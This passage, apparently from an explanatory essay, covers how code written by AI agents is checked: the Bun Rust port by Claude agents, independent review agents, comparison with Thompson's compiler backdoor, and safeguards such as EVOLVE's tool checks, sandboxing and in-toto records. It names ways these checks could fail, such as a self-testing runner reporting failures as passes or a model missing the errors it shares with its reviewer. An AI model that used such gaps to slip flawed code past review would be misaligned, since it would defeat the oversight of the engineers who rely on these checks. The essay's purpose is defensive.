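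The Rust version added more than a million lines of code, which would take an engineer about a year of full-time work to read at 500 lines an hour. Sumner read samples of the agents' output and relied on other checks for the rest. Bun already had a test suite with about a million assertions, each of which compares a result with the expected one. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without being translated, and the purpose of one workflow was to make every test pass. Two more Claude agents reviewed every change. They saw only the new code, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong.

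These reviews caught real bugs. In one, the new code called another library to close a connection, which that library does a moment later. But Rust released the connection's memory before then, so the library would have used the released memory and then released it again. The code still compiled. Rust's guarantees don't cover code marked "unsafe", which a program like Bun needs when it works with libraries in other languages. Sumner planned to reduce the amount of unsafe code later. His account is detailed, but he works for Anthropic, which sells the model that did the work.

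This resembles Thompson's attack in that a tool helps to build its own successor, and nobody can establish that the tool is safe just by reading the code. But nothing suggests that anyone hid something in Bun, and its changes are in source code that people can inspect. More importantly, Thompson's compiler copies the backdoor automatically, whereas a bug in Bun doesn't pass into Claude, and it doesn't pass into the next version of Bun unless an agent leaves it there or something prevents the tests from detecting it.

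A flaw could still persist in two ways. Bun includes its own test runner, so if a new version runs its own tests, a bug that reports failures as passes could conceal other bugs. Adding a few tests that are supposed to fail would easily expose this. A problem that is harder to fix is that the same model writes and reviews the code. Hiding the writer's reasoning from the reviewers stops them from being persuaded by it, but they still have the same training. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of mistake, it could make that mistake again even in a complete rewrite, unlike Thompson's backdoor, which survives because the compiler copies it.

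Programmers can defend against Thompson's attack with David A. Wheeler's "diverse double-compiling". They build the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, use the result to build the same source again, and compare the second result with the suspect compiler bit by bit. Any difference is a warning that the suspect compiler may have been tampered with. This works because a compiler normally produces the same output every time it builds the same source. But two models that write the same library will produce different code even if neither adds anything malicious, so comparing their code bit by bit can't show whether one of them did.

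Comparing behaviour is the nearest substitute. Bun's engineers can give the old Zig version and the new Rust version the same input and investigate any difference. They also have a test suite that existed before the port and a Rust compiler that Claude didn't write, so Claude's code isn't checked only with software Claude wrote. This protection will weaken if agents start writing the tests too and the Zig version becomes too outdated to compare against.

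### Which safeguards work?

The safeguard with the best evidence is an independent check before a tool enters the shared library. In EVOLVE, another agent inspects each new guardrail tool for the ten types of flaw. If it finds one, it repairs the tool and checks again, for up to three rounds. The system discards any tool that still fails. The four security researchers examined samples from before and after this process.

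| Benchmark | Flawed tools before the check | Flawed tools after the check |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 32 of 120 | 10 of 120 |
| ASSEBench | 29 of 120 | 9 of 120 |
| AgentHarm | 25 of 120 | 7 of 120 |

The share of flawed tools fell from 24% to 7%. If twenty programs share one function, this would lower the average number of flawed programs from 4.8 to 1.4. But the researchers looked only for the ten types of flaw that the checking agent looked for, so the 7% excludes other types. A security check also can't show that a tool gives the right answers, which requires held-out conformance tests. The agent that wrote the tool shouldn't supply either kind of check.

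A check at this stage will miss tools that become dangerous only in a new setting. Shao and colleagues therefore propose scanning each tool before an agent saves it and having a model assess it again whenever an agent wants to reuse it for something else. They didn't test this proposal, but it deserves a test because careless use of sound tools was nearly as common in their experiment as vulnerable tools. They also recommend running agents' code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. This limits the damage from flaws the checks miss.

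Records of origin would help mainly after someone discovers a problem. In a system called in-toto, published in 2019, the person or program responsible for each step in producing a package signs a statement of what they received and what they made, so that a user can verify the whole chain. For an agent-written tool, the record could include the model, the harness, the instructions, any copied code and the tests the tool passed. If the archive function proved unsafe, its owner could find other tools from the same session and every program that uses the function. A note of the intended use, such as "archives from trusted sources only", might also stop an agent from reusing the tool carelessly.

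No one seems to have measured how much such records reduce harm when agents write the code. A signature shows who made a package but not whether it is safe, and an attacker can sign a malicious package under a name that a model invented. Shao and colleagues recommend combining records with a tested way to return to an earlier version, so that a flaw can be removed once its source is known.

When code is too long to read, a human engineer can compromise by reviewing only its interface. The public functions of clirs, their defaults and their errors would fill a few pages, and an engineer could check whether they make sense without reading the parser. The engineer could also require the designer to state which functions open files, contact the network or run commands. Nobody has measured how many problems this would catch, and it would miss some that the interface doesn't show. A function called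 `extract(archive, folder)` looks harmless even if it doesn't check for paths that begin with `../`.

Reviewers would therefore need to see each function's promised behaviour as well as its name and arguments, with a test for each promise that matters. This would also reveal the kind of change that Patel and colleagues found most troublesome in agents' code, where a function keeps its name but handles errors differently. A mistake in most of clirs would be only a nuisance, so an engineer with little time should start with the functions that handle passwords, files or text from strangers, and read all the code behind them.
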